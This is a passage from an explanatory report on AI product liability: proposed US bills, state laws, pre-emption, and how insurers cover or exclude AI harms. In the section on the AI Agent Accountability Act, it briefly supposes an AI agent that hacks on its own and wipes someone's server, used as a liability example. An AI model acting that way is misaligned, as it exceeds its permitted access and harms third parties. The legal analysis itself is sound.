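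The AI LEAD Act would expose developers to more lawsuits. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Bexis lists its four grounds of liability: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective condition that is "unreasonably dangerous". According to the copy of the bill on congress.wiki, the design claim requires proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care, so it does not cover errors that remain despite such care. The strict liability claim might cover them, but the bill's wording closely follows section 402A, and judges would again have to decide whether a wrong answer from a carefully built model is a defect.

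Victims could also ask the court to infer a defect without identifying a specific one, which helps when the developer holds the evidence. Individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general could all sue, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A deployer that substantially changes or deliberately misuses a system could also be liable, but Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that the deployer could ask for dismissal if the developer was available and solvent. State law would survive unless it conflicted with the act.

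Hawley promoted a narrower proposal at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. He and Senator Chris Murphy announced it the next day as the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose intent requirement is hard to apply to an agent acting on its own. The fullest account is *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer would face civil and criminal liability for hacking by its agent if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. Operators would be liable for reckless deployment.

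The words "should have known" partly remove the incentive to stay ignorant, since a developer could not escape liability by refusing to test its agent's hacking skills. But the bill imposes liability only for negligence, and only for one kind of harm. If the developer had reasonable safeguards and they failed, the owner of the wiped server could recover nothing under the bill. At the hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead.

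Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would also impose strict liability, but only for catastrophes and only on the developers of the most advanced models. The institute argues that victims cannot prove fault when the relevant choices are hidden inside a few laboratories. That is a good reason to change the burden of proof, but it does not by itself show that a developer should still pay after proving it was careful.

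| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | If the developer took every known precaution | If it left out an affordable precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Introduced June 2025 | Immune when a professional uses the model | Also immune, unless reckless |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced September 2025 | Liable only if the model is still defective | Liable |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced October 2026 | Not liable | Liable for hacking that it should have anticipated |
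| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Liable | Liable |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Model state bill, July 2026 | Liable for catastrophes | Liable for catastrophes |

None of the federal proposals appears to have become law, and any that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that holding creators liable for what they build was the best guarantee of safety.

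### State laws and pre-emption

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives a developer a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including attempts to make the model misbehave. This rewards developers for looking for problems, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so the defence does not affect a patient's negligence claim. California's AB 316 also leaves negligence claims over residual errors unchanged, because a developer can still argue that it was careful.

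Florida's attorney general has proposed applying aiding-and-abetting law to AI developers and deployers. Forkast reports that the proposal would also make companies liable for failing to deal with known loopholes. This is fair in one sense, because a developer can't deal with a loophole it doesn't know about. But unless the law also punishes a failure to look, it gives developers a reason not to search for loopholes that would be expensive to close.

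Congress could override some of these laws. The Great American AI Act would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models for three years, but not laws on use or deployment, according to ArcaMax. General negligence law would probably survive because it was not written specifically for model development, although a developer might argue that a verdict about its training methods regulates development. Senators have also discussed a federal duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Any immunity from tort suits would depend on the wording of the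 final text, as it did in *Levine* and *Riegel*.

### What insurers cover

A firm can pass part of its liability to an insurer, but insurers have begun to limit what they accept. Since January 2026, the standard policy forms that many American insurers share have included optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. Either exclusion could apply to the job applicant's claim, and the broad one might leave the developer without cover for the wiped server. Because insurers choose whether to add these exclusions, two developers with otherwise similar policies may have quite different protection. A hospital's malpractice insurance is separate and may still pay for a nurse's mistake in relying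 on a model.

Specialist insurers sell cover for AI failures. One of them, Armilla, sells through the Lloyd's of London market and assesses a model's performance before issuing a policy. In a 2025 Financial Times example, the policy might pay for resulting claims if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% at the start of the policy to 85%. This covers the deterioration but not the original 5% of wrong answers, so the buyer may still have to bear the cost of the model's residual errors.

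Insurers could in principle reward lower error rates. Claims about serious injuries are too rare for an insurer to learn much from a single year, but tests produce results immediately. If an insurer puts 10,000 dosing questions to each of two models with error rates of 1% and 2%, it should see about 100 errors from the first and 200 from the second. Chance would typically move those totals by only 10 or 15. The insurer could charge less to cover the better model that same day, though it would need evidence that fewer wrong answers on the test also meant fewer injured patients.

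The liability rule limits the premium discount an insurer can offer a developer for preventing injuries. In the hospital dosing example, if the developer were strictly liable, its insurer could offer a discount of up to $1 million a year for a method that prevented the last two injuries. Under negligence, the insurer would save only the cost of defending the cases, so the discount could not exceed that amount.

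Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million loss. If the losses are independent, it expects ten a year and will hardly ever see more than twenty. If all the hospitals use the same model and the only danger is a faulty update that hits them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $5 billion in the other. The average is $50 million a year in both cases, but few insurers could survive a $5 billion loss, so they have a reason to cap their cover or exclude AI altogether.

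Insurance does not remove the incentive to stay ignorant either, because insurers base premiums on the claims that victims win rather than the harm they suffer. In the example of the confused units, an insurer expects to pay $200,000 for the unexamined flaw, so it can offer a discount of roughly that amount to a developer that runs the study and makes any necessary repair. The study and repair would cost the developer $700,000.
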